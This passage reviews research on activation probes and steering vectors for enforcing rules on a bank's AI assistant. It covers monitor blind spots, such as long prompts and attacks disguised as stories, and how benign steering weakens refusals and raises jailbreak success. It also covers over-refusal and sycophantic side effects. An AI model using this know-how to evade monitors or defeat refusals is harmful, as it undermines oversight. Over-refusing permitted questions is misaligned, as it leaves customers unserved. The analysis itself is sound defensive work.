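Other evidence is mixed. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), OpenAI's interpretability team also found that SAE probes beat plain ones when computing power was limited. When more was available, the team recommended asking the model about the text and then probing its activations. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two Goodfire employees, list personal data among the tasks on which SAE features sometimes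 do worse than raw activations. One of the two, Myra Deng, was an author of the Rakuten report.

By late 2026, engineers building detectors for large models seem to have settled on plain activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares the designs of seven probes, including ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and none uses SAE features. This shows what the engineers chose, but it doesn't directly test plain activations against SAE features.

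SAEs might still help a business that has no labelled examples, since they find features in unlabelled text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested a related method that picks out individual neurons that already respond to harmful text. These neurons usually beat keyword search but did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If the same holds for business rules, a bank could start with such a detector while it collects labels.

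### Probes that enforce safety policies

Google and Anthropic use similar methods to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks or weapons. Each company holds its own model's weights, so it can read the activations of the model that is answering and doesn't need a sidecar.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Anthropic first used separate classifier models, which added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cheaper system that combines a linear probe on Claude's activations with a small external classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch attacks that the other misses. According to the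 research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), both companies have deployed systems in which a probe checks each exchange first.

| Reported by | Source of the activations | Compared with | Cost advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | A sidecar that runs only for this purpose | GPT-5 Mini; Claude Opus 4.1 | 10 times; 500 times |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | The model that is already answering | The small external classifier alone | 100 times |
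| Kramár and colleagues | The model that is already answering | Gemini models prompted as judges | Over 10,000 times |

The Gemini probe needs little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Rakuten has to run an eight-billion-parameter model on every message to obtain activations. A bank that rents a closed model should therefore expect savings closer to Rakuten's.

Google's system can also use an LLM judge for difficult cases. It allows a prompt if the probe's score is below one threshold, flags it if the score is above a higher one, and sends anything in between to the judge. When about 8% of prompts went to the judge, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the judge alone, although the margins of error were wide.

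Google's priorities were the reverse of Rakuten's. In choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare and false alarms annoy legitimate users. A bank would have to set its own weights, since both recommending an investment to the wrong customer and refusing thousands of ordinary questions could harm it. A detector tuned for Google or Rakuten might work poorly for the bank.

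Long texts caused errors that tests on short texts would not have revealed. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens. If 20 harmful tokens score 5 each and 9,980 harmless ones score −1, the average is about −0.99, almost the same as for a wholly harmless text. In Google's tests, such a probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Taking the highest score in the text solves this but gives a long text more chances to trigger a false alarm. One such probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The probe that the researchers selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. Rakuten's 128-token chunks also limit the problem.

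The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when prompted as a judge. These misses matter less for most commercial rules, since few customers will disguise a request for, say, an opinion on a rival bank's mortgage.

### Recognising a category and applying a rule

Personal data is easy to detect in one respect, because an email address looks much the same whoever runs the assistant. Detecting it means recognising a category, with little need to interpret a rule. This is partly true of the ban on mentioning competitors, but applying the ban on recommending investments requires interpreting its exception for matched customers.

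Cyber misuse is a closer comparison, since scanning a network can be either a security check or the start of an attack. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built a probe on the company's Beam model to detect such misuse. They trained it on over a million chunks of conversation, which an LLM judge had labelled by working through a fixed series of policy questions. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, against 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that was given the text with the policy in its prompt.

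The two scored almost the same over whole conversations, at 94.1% and 92.6%, so the probe was mainly better at locating the harm. That would help a bank that wants to block part of an answer and keep the rest. But Kimi K3 made one quick judgement per chunk, while the probe had been trained on the results of a much more laborious process. The probe also raised more false alarms, flagging 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, compared with 0.03% for Kimi K3.

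Running the probe on the same processors as Beam cut the model's output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss to 0.6% but required five processors instead of four.

The probe enforces one fixed policy on one model. Changing the policy currently requires new labels and more training, for example if a bank starts offering targeted support. With an LLM judge, the bank could instead edit a paragraph of the judge's instructions. Alfano and colleagues hope to develop probes that similarly accept a new rule as a prompt.

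## Experiments on making a model refuse a chosen topic

Adding a refusal direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse almost everything. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that the direction makes models decline even harmless questions, according to *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026). A bank that wants its assistant to decline questions about competitors therefore needs software that adds the direction only when a customer asks such a question. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, a team mostly from IBM, introduced a method for this that later researchers have used as a baseline.

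### Two vectors and a threshold

The method uses a condition vector to detect the topic and a behaviour vector to cause the refusal.

1. To get the behaviour vector, the software combines 100 ordinary instructions with 100 openings that refuse or comply, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", which gives 10,000 contrasting pairs. At each layer, it averages the activations over the opening words, centres them around their common mean, and finds the direction along which they vary most (the first principal component).
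2. To get the condition vector, it does the same with prompts on the topic and prompts on other subjects, but averages over all the tokens in each prompt.
3. A search then tries different layers and thresholds for the condition, and keeps the combination that best separates the training prompts, measured by F1 score. The researchers choose the layers and strength of the behaviour vector by hand.
4. When a user sends a prompt, the software checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition holds, the software adds the behaviour vector for every token of the reply.

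The update rule is:

h' = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here v is the behaviour vector and α is its strength. The projection, proj_c h = ((h·c)/(c·c)) c, is the part of the activation h that lies along the condition vector c. The function sim is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The switch f is 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of the threshold and 0 otherwise.

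With c = (0, 1), the activation (3, 4) has the projection (0, 4), and the similarity between the activation and its projection is 0.8. For (6, 2) the similarity is about 0.32, so a threshold of 0.5 would turn steering on for the first prompt only. The measure ignores sign, so (3, −4) also scores 0.8, although it points away from the concept.

The search also determines whether steering should start above or below the threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, an eight-billion-parameter model, the condition for harmful requests is met when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. If an operator reverses the comparison, the software steers the prompts it previously left alone.

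### Refusal rates with and without the condition

Lee and colleagues first used the method on harmful requests. They tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. The table gives the refusal rates for four of the models, first on harmful prompts and then on harmless ones.

| Model | No steering | Always steered | Steered on condition |
|---|---|---|---|
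| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

Adding the condition solved most of the original problem. With conditional steering, the seven models refused 70–91% of harmful prompts and 2–7% of harmless ones. For comparison, Llama 2 13B, which its developer had trained to refuse harmful requests, refused 88.4% and 3.0% without steering.

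The way the researchers counted refusals may make the method look more effective than it is. They counted any reply containing a word such as "sorry", "harm" or "illegal", as well as any that a classifier labelled a refusal. A reply that answered a harmful request and added a warning could therefore count as a refusal. A bank chatbot's helpful reply, such as "I'm sorry your card was stolen. Here is how to block it", could also count as one.

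Even a low rate of over-refusal causes many wrong refusals when most questions are permitted. Suppose the bank's assistant gets 10,000 questions a day, 100 of them about competitors, and refuses at the same rates as Hermes 2 Pro. With steering, it would refuse about 83 of the 100 questions about competitors and about 238 of the 9,900 permitted ones. Without steering, it would refuse about 99 of the permitted questions, so topic blocking would add roughly 139 wrong refusals a day.

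### Combining conditions and confining a model

Lee and colleagues also built conditions for five narrower categories: hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning. The software can combine these with "or", so that a model refuses prompts that match either of two topics. Llama 3.1 already refused many prompts about hate speech and crime. With two added conditions, it also refused legal and health questions but still answered ordinary ones.

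Combinations were less reliable when the researchers added refusal for some categories while removing it for others. The conditions could conflict, which weakened the new refusals. A business might well want to do both. For example, a health service might find a model too reluctant to discuss sex but too willing to give legal advice.

The researchers could also confine a model to one domain by reversing the comparison, so that it refused everything except health questions, for instance. This method needs no list of forbidden topics, and it worked even on categories absent from the training data, including gambling and financial advice. It worked better when the permitted domain was very different in meaning from everything else. For example, confining a model to hate speech was more effective than confining it to legal opinions.

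### The bank's rules as conditions

The third rule, against discussing competitors, seems the easiest to turn into a condition. The bank would collect prompts about rival banks and about its own products, and the software would compute the condition vector from them. But "What is the rate on your mortgage?" and "What is the rate on their mortgage?" are close in meaning, and the results on confinement suggest that close domains are hard to separate. Like a word filter, the condition would probably also catch customers who want to switch from a rival.

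The second rule, on recommending investments, is harder still because the condition vector can't detect whether the bank has matched the customer. The bank could use ordinary software to turn steering off for matched customers, but that would unblock all recommendations, and the exception covers only the ready-made suggestion for the customer's group.

Another problem is that the software checks the condition only once, before the reply begins. If a customer asks which fund suits someone retiring in five years and what it charges, the condition may hold for the whole prompt. The software then adds the behaviour vector to every token of the reply, so the customer is unlikely to learn the charge. If a customer asks only about charges and the model also recommends a fund, the software will not intervene because it has already made its check.

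### Leaving permitted prompts unchanged

A condition that is either on or off treats a borderline prompt in the same way as a blatant one. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the switch with a matrix Δ that computes a different steering vector for each activation:

h' = h + λΔh

The matrix has to make Δh zero for permitted prompts, so that steering has no effect, and equal to the refusal direction r for forbidden ones.

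To meet the first requirement, the software finds directions in which the activations of permitted prompts have no component (their null space). If all permitted prompts have activations like (2, 0) and (5, 0), for example, Δ can use only the second coordinate. To add r to a forbidden prompt at (3, 4), Δ multiplies the second coordinate by r/4. A permitted prompt at (5, 0) then receives nothing, and a borderline one at (6, 2) receives half of r. Real activations vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so the software treats the directions with the least variation as having none. As a result, the activations of permitted prompts still shift a little.

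Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer and conditional steering on three models with 7–9 billion parameters, using seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. AlphaSteer stopped 92–98% of the attacks on average, and conditional steering stopped 67–81%. To measure over-refusal, they used safe questions that sound dangerous. The share of these questions that the models answered fell by 1.2–2.8 percentage points with AlphaSteer and by 2.4–5.6 with conditional steering.

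With conditional steering, all three models scored zero on two sets of maths problems. Without it, Qwen 2.5 7B had answered one of the sets with 96% accuracy. Sheng and colleagues think the condition wrongly classified the problems as malicious prompts. This would be a serious failure for a bank, whose customers ask how much interest they will pay.

It is probably not inherent to the method, however. In a later comparison, other researchers chose settings that kept any loss on a broad knowledge test small, and conditional steering left Qwen 2.5 7B's score on that test unchanged at 74%. A bank could choose settings the same way, but only for the kinds of question it had thought to test.

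### Steering some tokens more than others

That comparison comes from Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, mostly at Apple. Their method, DSAS, decides separately for each token how strongly to steer:

t' = (1 − g(t)) · t + g(t) · T(t)

Here t is the token's activation, T(t) is that activation after any existing steering method is applied, and g(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that a simple probe computes. A value near 0 leaves the activation nearly unchanged, and a value near 1 applies nearly the full change. The software needs only 32 example sentences to avoid, 32 that show the desired behaviour and 32 that it should leave unchanged.

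Because the probe runs throughout the reply, it could catch an unprompted recommendation halfway through an answer about charges. It might also block only part of an answer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues didn't test either case. Their main experiment aimed to reduce toxic language. The table gives the toxicity scores in per cent, with settings that limited the damage to other abilities.

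| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.4 | 18.5 |
| Conditional steering | 11.1 | 14.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 16.3 | 6.9 |
| Simple addition | 14.2 | 4.5 |
| Simple addition with DSAS | 9.8 | 3.5 |

AlphaSteer did worse than conditional steering on the Qwen model, although it had easily beaten conditional steering in the AlphaSteer paper's own tests. Simple addition beat both on Gemma. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the newest method may not do best on a buyer's rules.

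Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tried to suppress a harmless topic, bananas. They published only a few example replies and no success rate. Given a story about a monkey that eats 20 bananas a day, one version of the steered model continued with apples and pears, another with cheese, and a third with near-nonsense about files. An unrelated story about an old man stayed coherent with DSAS but turned into computer code or an ancient Chinese text without it.

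The examples of desired behaviour were all refusals, but in these replies the model changed the subject instead of refusing. A customer who asks about a rival's mortgage and gets an answer about savings accounts may not realise that the model is following a rule. Anthropic requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with, and changing the subject in this way would not meet that requirement.

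Later work includes *GAPS* (2026), which selects the individual neurons to steer at each step of a reply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model towards offering a constructive alternative instead of a flat refusal. This would suit the bank, which would rather explain a fund's charges than send the customer away.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

The bank could also write the rule in the system prompt, so steering is worth the trouble only if it works better than prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Each method had to work a concept into replies to ordinary instructions. An LLM judge scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it incorporated the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. A zero on any of these made the overall score zero.

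Prompting averaged 0.894, and three kinds of fine-tuning averaged between 0.615 and 0.741. Steering with a difference-of-means vector scored 0.239, and steering with SAE features scored 0.165. Both steering methods scored lower even though the researchers gave them an advantage by picking the best of 14 strengths for each concept.

Activations worked well for detecting concepts, although they worked poorly for inserting them. The difference of means detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.942, slightly better than the 0.929 of a prompted language model. However, a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so many of the concepts must have been easy to spot from vocabulary.

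Newer steering methods have closed much of the gap with fine-tuning and prompting. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that steering with SAE features came close to one of the fine-tuning methods when labelled examples guided the choice of features. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate the prompt's uneven effect, and it scored 1.120 on the larger Gemma model, against 1.075 for prompting.

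The method learns from a prompt that already works, so the business still has to write a good prompt. Results were mixed on a second test, which measured how well models followed formatting instructions. On the larger Gemma model, prompting succeeded 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. Steering was difficult here partly because some instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single direction can't express. The bank's exception for matched customers is the same kind of detail.

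Combining a prompt with steering worked best. Success on the formatting test rose from 62–86% to 83–93% across four models, although the replies usually became somewhat less coherent. A bank could similarly keep its system prompt and add steering to reinforce it.

These tests mostly measured whether a model could be made to add something. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) also tested suppression, which is closer to topic blocking. Their steering method kept working under jailbreaks that defeated prompting. This may be the best reason for a business to consider steering, since a customer can try to argue a model out of its instructions but can't remove a steering vector by typing.

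The evidence on refusal itself is less favourable to prompts. Lee and colleagues found that conditional steering usually confined models to one domain better than a prompt did. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), also from IBM, tested several ways to confine a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to permitted tasks, but did not test steering vectors. The table gives the percentage of requests that the model refused when the permitted tasks included summarising and judging sentiment.

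| Method | Permitted | Forbidden, kind seen in training | Forbidden, new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10 | 70 | 42 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 95 | 28 |
| Circuit breakers | 10 | 100 | 79 |
| Probe | 19 | 100 | 91 |

Circuit breakers are a form of training that scrambles a model's activations on forbidden requests. A probe reads the activations of an unchanged model, and the software refuses a request if the probe flags it.

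Fine-tuning caused almost no over-refusal but missed most forbidden requests of a new kind. The small Llama model that scored over 99% on blacklisted topics may have the same weakness, which its test would not have revealed. More varied examples helped a lot. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe.

The probe has a practical advantage over conditional steering because software can send a stock message every time the probe flags a request. A behaviour vector may fail to produce a refusal even when the condition works. Danube 3, for example, refused only 77% of harmful prompts with steering always on. If the bank only needs a plain refusal, it would therefore do better to use the detector without steering.

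The poor results for prompting probably understate what it can do today. Yunis and colleagues quote a system prompt of only two short sentences, and the models in both IBM studies were small and are now old. In AxBench, prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma model and almost 1.1 on the larger one, while the score for simple steering barely improved. Liu and colleagues found low error rates with prompts alone, at least for single rules.

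### Reliability

A vector that works in one model can't simply be reused in another. Lee and colleagues used a steering strength of 1.1 for Zephyr Beta and 26 for Danube 3. The threshold for harmful requests was 0.558 in Zephyr Beta, more than ten times the threshold in Hermes 2 Pro. If the bank upgrades its model, it has to extract the vectors and find the settings again. It must also check that steering hasn't weakened the new model's refusal of dangerous requests. Most of the IBM experiments took under an hour to reproduce, so testing the new settings would probably take longer than finding them.

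Reliability also varies by topic. According to *Genesis Steering* (2026), Braun and colleagues found in 2025 that steering works better when the activations of the two groups of examples are far apart and the differences between paired examples point in similar directions. A bank can measure both before deployment. Prompts that name a competitor may well meet both conditions, but requests for a recommendation come in many forms, from "Is now a good time to buy?" to "What would you do?", so their differences may point in many directions.

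*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether AlphaSteer works on such models.

Test sets are often too small to measure over-refusal. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), for example, evaluates each of its 11 steering tasks on 50 prompts. With 50 prompts, the bank couldn't tell whether its assistant refused 1% or 3% of permitted questions, a difference of about 200 customers a day. To tell, it would need to test at least several hundred permitted questions.

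These experiments also didn't test long conversations. Lee and colleagues tested single prompts, and the replies in AxBench stopped after 128 tokens. A customer might mention a rival in the first message and ask about the bank's own loans in the next ten. If the condition averages over the whole conversation, the model might keep refusing after the rival is no longer relevant, or fail to refuse when a rival is mentioned briefly later on.

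Tests of several rules have also been easier than real use. In the IBM experiments on combined conditions, the researchers told the language model that wrote the prompts to keep each prompt to a single category. The test therefore didn't include prompts that fall under two rules at once, and Liu and colleagues found that prompted models made many more errors on such prompts.

### Topics and near misses

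Most of these experiments target harmful requests or simple concepts, in models with 1.5–32 billion parameters. Business rules often allow a topic but forbid certain acts within it. For example, a bank's assistant may be allowed to discuss funds but not to recommend one. A detector for the topic of funds would block the permitted discussion as well as the recommendations.

One example in the training data for the IBM condition on "legal opinions" asks for a summary of the laws on intellectual property, and another asks for three aspects of copyright law. A firm that forbids legal advice might be happy to answer both requests, since they ask only for information. The contrasting examples came from subjects such as health and crime, so the condition had no examples from which to learn the difference between information and advice.

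A bank could improve on this by contrasting "What does this fund charge?" with "Should I buy this fund?". Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues did something similar for bananas, pairing a sentence about the plant's scientific name with one about the cat's.

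## Experiments on the side effects of steering

A business that steers a model usually wants to change one thing, such as its tone or the format of its replies, but the steering vector can also change how often the model helps with dangerous requests, how accurate it is and which opinions it agrees with. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong et al.) studies the most serious of these effects, which is that steering for a benign purpose can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

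### Useful vectors and harmful answers

In these experiments, the developer steers the model to make it more useful. People who want harmful answers have access only to text, not to the vector. Xiong and colleagues tested two vectors on three open models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B).

The first vector reduces needless refusals. It is a refusal vector like the one Lee and colleagues used, with the sign reversed. The second vector makes the model reply in JSON. It is the average difference in activations between 400 requests with an instruction to use JSON and the same requests without it. At each token, the software adds just enough of this vector to match its average level in the requests with the instruction.

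Both vectors had their intended effects. The table compares these benefits with the share of harmful requests that the models refused, as judged by two classifiers. All figures are percentages, given before and after steering.

| Model and vector | Benefit | Harmful requests refused, first classifier | Harmful requests refused, second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, fewer refusals | Harmless requests refused: 9 → 6 | 85 → 79 | 90 → 83 |
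| Llama 3, fewer refusals | Harmless requests refused: 2 → 0 | 25 → 11 | 86 → 30 |
| Gemma, fewer refusals | Harmless requests refused: 18 → 1 | 85 → 53 | 90 → 68 |
| Llama 2, JSON | Valid JSON: 61 → 74 | 85 → 75 | 90 → 86 |
| Llama 3, JSON | Valid JSON: 63 → 69 | 25 → 23 | 86 → 83 |
| Gemma, JSON | Valid JSON: 69 → 81 | 85 → 70 | 90 → 85 |

The classifiers' results for the unsteered Llama 3 differ so much that at least one classifier must be unreliable on that model. Both classifiers measured fewer refusals in every model with either vector, but the second measured a drop of only 3–5 percentage points for the JSON vector.

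Xiong and colleagues also used HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, with a classifier that judges whether the answers are harmful. The vector against refusals raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, or from 8 answers to 154, though the paper's appendix gives 4% and 36%. The benefit was that the model answered two more harmless requests out of 100. The JSON vector raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from zero to 11.5%.

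Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. One attack succeeded on 77% of the requests with the unsteered Llama 2, 95% with the first vector and 89% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but the researchers tested them on only 50 requests, and with the JSON vector one attack succeeded on just two more requests and the other on three more.

A commercial rule can therefore unintentionally weaken a safety rule. The bank might steer its assistant to turn fewer customers away, or to use a format that its app can read, and miss the damage to safety if it checked only for those improvements. A general measure of reply quality would not have revealed the damage either, since the vector against refusals raised that score in all three models.

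These models date from 2023 and 2024. The software steered every input, including the harmful ones. The researchers chose the strength of the first vector by testing Llama 3 and used it for all three models, so a careful developer might have found a gentler setting. Xiong and colleagues note that earlier researchers found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

### How a harmless vector could weaken refusal

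Xiong and colleagues offer two linked explanations, one of which concerns the first few words of a reply. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A reply that begins with "Sorry" usually becomes a refusal, while one that begins with "Sure" or the opening brace of a JSON object more often becomes an answer. If steering makes refusing openings less likely, the model therefore tends to refuse less often.

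To test this, the researchers measured how much steering changed the model's probabilities at each token of 125 harmful answers. The change was largest in the first few tokens and then levelled off. This fits the explanation, but they measured only the size of the change, not whether the model became less likely to open with a refusal. A vector that makes replies start with a brace would change the probabilities at the first token in either case.

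The other explanation is that steering moves the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. Suppose the model refuses a request if its score, the dot product of its activation with w = (0, 1), is above 3. A harmful request with activation (3, 4) scores 4, so the model refuses it. The developer now adds 3v, where v = (1, −0.5), to change a property that the first coordinate represents. This moves the activation to (6, 2.5), which scores 2.5, so the model answers. In general, adding αv changes the score by α(w·v), whatever the developer intended v to do.

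A simple probe could separate harmful from harmless requests at every layer of Llama 3. On a two-dimensional map of one late layer, 60.8% of harmful requests crossed into the harmless region under the vector against refusals, and 58.2% did under the JSON vector. The researchers caution that such maps are only illustrative, and the similarity of the two shares is another reason for caution. Crossing into the harmless region can't be enough to make the model answer, because on the other set of harmful requests the vector against refusals cut Llama 3's refusals by 56 points and the JSON vector cut them by three, according to the second classifier.

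Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, provide stronger evidence on the role of direction. They steered six models with 3–32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy, and measured how similar each vector was to the model's refusal direction. In five models, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected a simple jailbreak. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made the jailbreak more effective, and those that pointed along it made the jailbreak less effective. In the smallest model, similarity explained almost none of the variation.

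When Li and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the vectors, the effect on harmful answers shrank by only 11–25% on average. The refusal direction is therefore part of the cause but probably not most of it.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, dispute that similarity to the refusal direction is even useful as a warning sign. In two Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B, they found that vectors more similar to that direction did not increase refusal more. The researchers scored replies to ordinary and borderline requests rather than jailbreak success, which may explain the disagreement. Still, the bank shouldn't assume that a vector is safe because it is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction.

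### Tests on somewhat newer models

Goyal and Daumé (2026) found less damage on plain requests in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. They steered four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. Their training examples also included refusals of harmful requests, so that the models would keep refusing them.

With a difference-of-means vector, Llama 3.1 answered 92% of the harmless questions, up from 84%. The share of safe replies to plain harmful requests fell only slightly, from 97% to 93%, but the share for the same requests with jailbreaks added fell from 55% to 27%. Resistance to jailbreaks fell on all four models, even with a method designed to keep the vector separate from genuine refusal.

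Goyal and Daumé's results on plain requests probably differ from Xiong and colleagues' partly because the two teams chose the steering strength differently. Goyal and Daumé picked the strength that best separated harmless questions from harmful ones, while Xiong and colleagues looked mainly at usefulness. Careful tuning can apparently preserve refusals of plain harmful requests without making those refusals resistant to attack.

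None of these models is new as of late 2026, and none has more than 32 billion parameters, whereas CTGT reports steering a model with about 120 billion. Larger models are not obviously safer to steer, since Li and colleagues found that the larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family were more sensitive to a vector's similarity to refusal.

### Accuracy, bias and unrelated behaviour

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Goyal and Daumé found no significant loss on tests of knowledge and mathematics, except with one method on Qwen. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to refuse less, invent fewer facts or show less social bias, and reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. They had rejected settings that changed replies to ordinary prompts too much, which probably helped limit this effect.

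Steering with SAE features seems to have worse side effects. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found that it substantially lowered performance even when it controlled the intended behaviour. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that strengthening a refusal feature made a model more robust to attack but lowered its overall performance. Steering with a philosophy feature also lowered the model's benchmark scores, so the loss was not specific to refusal.

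In tests by Siu and colleagues, steering changed social behaviour, such as flattering the user or favouring particular products in recommendations, far more than reasoning. The worst decline in this category was 76%. Steering against invented or unsupported statements also shifted political opinions, making one model agree more with left-leaning statements and another more with right-leaning ones. A bank that steers its assistant to be more accurate might therefore want to check whether the assistant has also started to favour certain products.

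Even steering meant to reduce bias can have side effects. Anthropic found in 2024 that a feature apparently related to gender bias also affected age bias. Another feature, for neutrality, reduced bias on nine social dimensions with little apparent loss of the abilities tested. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering fine-tuned models against stereotypes mainly suppressed unrelated replies, and the overall scores did not show this. The finding is relevant to commercial use because businesses usually deploy fine-tuned models.

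Ong and colleagues measured side effects more broadly, using a judge that scored replies for 67 behaviours on a 1–4 scale. Steering one behaviour shifted an average of about 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The typical shift was small, at 0.20–0.25 points, but random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007.

Many of these side effects came from a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies. For instance, steering for initiative also tended to produce longer explanations. Some effects were asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A business that combines a vector for brand voice with one for caution can't assume that they will reinforce each other.

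Prompts also have side effects, so a fair test compares steering's side effects with those of prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, combining 11 measures of language quality, ability and safety into one score for side effects. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also having worse side effects. This includes the method by Heyman and Vandeputte that had outscored prompting at inserting concepts. Weakening the steering generally reduced both the side effects and the intended effect.

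Side effects were also larger when users wrote in languages other than English. A difference-of-means vector lowered the smaller model's relevance score, on a scale from 0 to 2, by 0.27 in English and by an average of 0.61 in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The prompt lowered the score by 0.11 in English and by an average of 0.20 in the other four languages. A British bank that tests only in English could miss a decline that mainly affects customers who write in other languages.

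### Conditional steering and vectors that refuse

Applying a vector only under a chosen condition should help, because the model would then be unsteered for most harmful requests. If the bank needs JSON only when its app requests account data, it has no reason to steer the rest of the conversation. But some harmful requests will meet the condition. For example, a vector that is active for questions about accounts would also be active when a customer asks how to hide the source of a deposit.

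Siu and colleagues found that conditional steering had about the same benefit as steering every input without their filter on settings. It had fewer side effects, but some remained. When they steered Llama 3.1 to stop contradicting the text it was given, the model became more biased and answered some harmful requests, even when the steering was conditional. When they steered against bias, the condition was also met too often, because the test questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to calibrate it.

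Vectors that increase refusal should carry the opposite risk, over-refusal. Li and colleagues found that vectors aligned with refusal made attacks succeed less often, but one they examined closely made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Sheng and colleagues' refusal steering also moves malicious prompts away from the harmless region. So if the bank blocks questions about competitors by adding refusal, over-refusal is probably the greater danger.

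This reassurance doesn't apply to every commercial rule. A health service that steers its assistant to discuss sex more freely is reducing refusal, much as Xiong and colleagues did. Making an assistant change the subject, or removing a topic's direction to suppress it, doesn't necessarily add any refusal. Nor does reversing a harmful vector reliably make it protective. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) found that steering Llama 3.1 in either direction along the same vectors could make it easier to attack.

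### Repairing a vector

Xiong and colleagues added safety examples to the data for their vector for reducing refusals. They paired 50 harmless instructions with the openings of compliant answers and 50 harmful requests with refusals. On Llama 3, the new vector reduced harmful answers to plain requests from 36% to 5%, close to the unsteered model's 4%. Under attack, the rate fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering. The model refused 1% of harmless requests, up from none. Goyal and Daumé's results with similar examples suggest that this change may not protect other models from attack.

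Li and Kasneci instead repair a finished vector. Their software searches for a direction r to remove from the vector, as removal steering does with activations. Removing r must restore refusals of harmful requests while keeping the intended behaviour nearly the same and not making the model refuse more harmless requests. In the example above, removing r = (0, 1) from v = (1, −0.5) leaves (1, 0). The first coordinate still changes as the developer wanted, but the harmful request keeps its score of 4 and the model refuses it.

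The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that the models answered, over seven tests with and without jailbreaks.

| Setting | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

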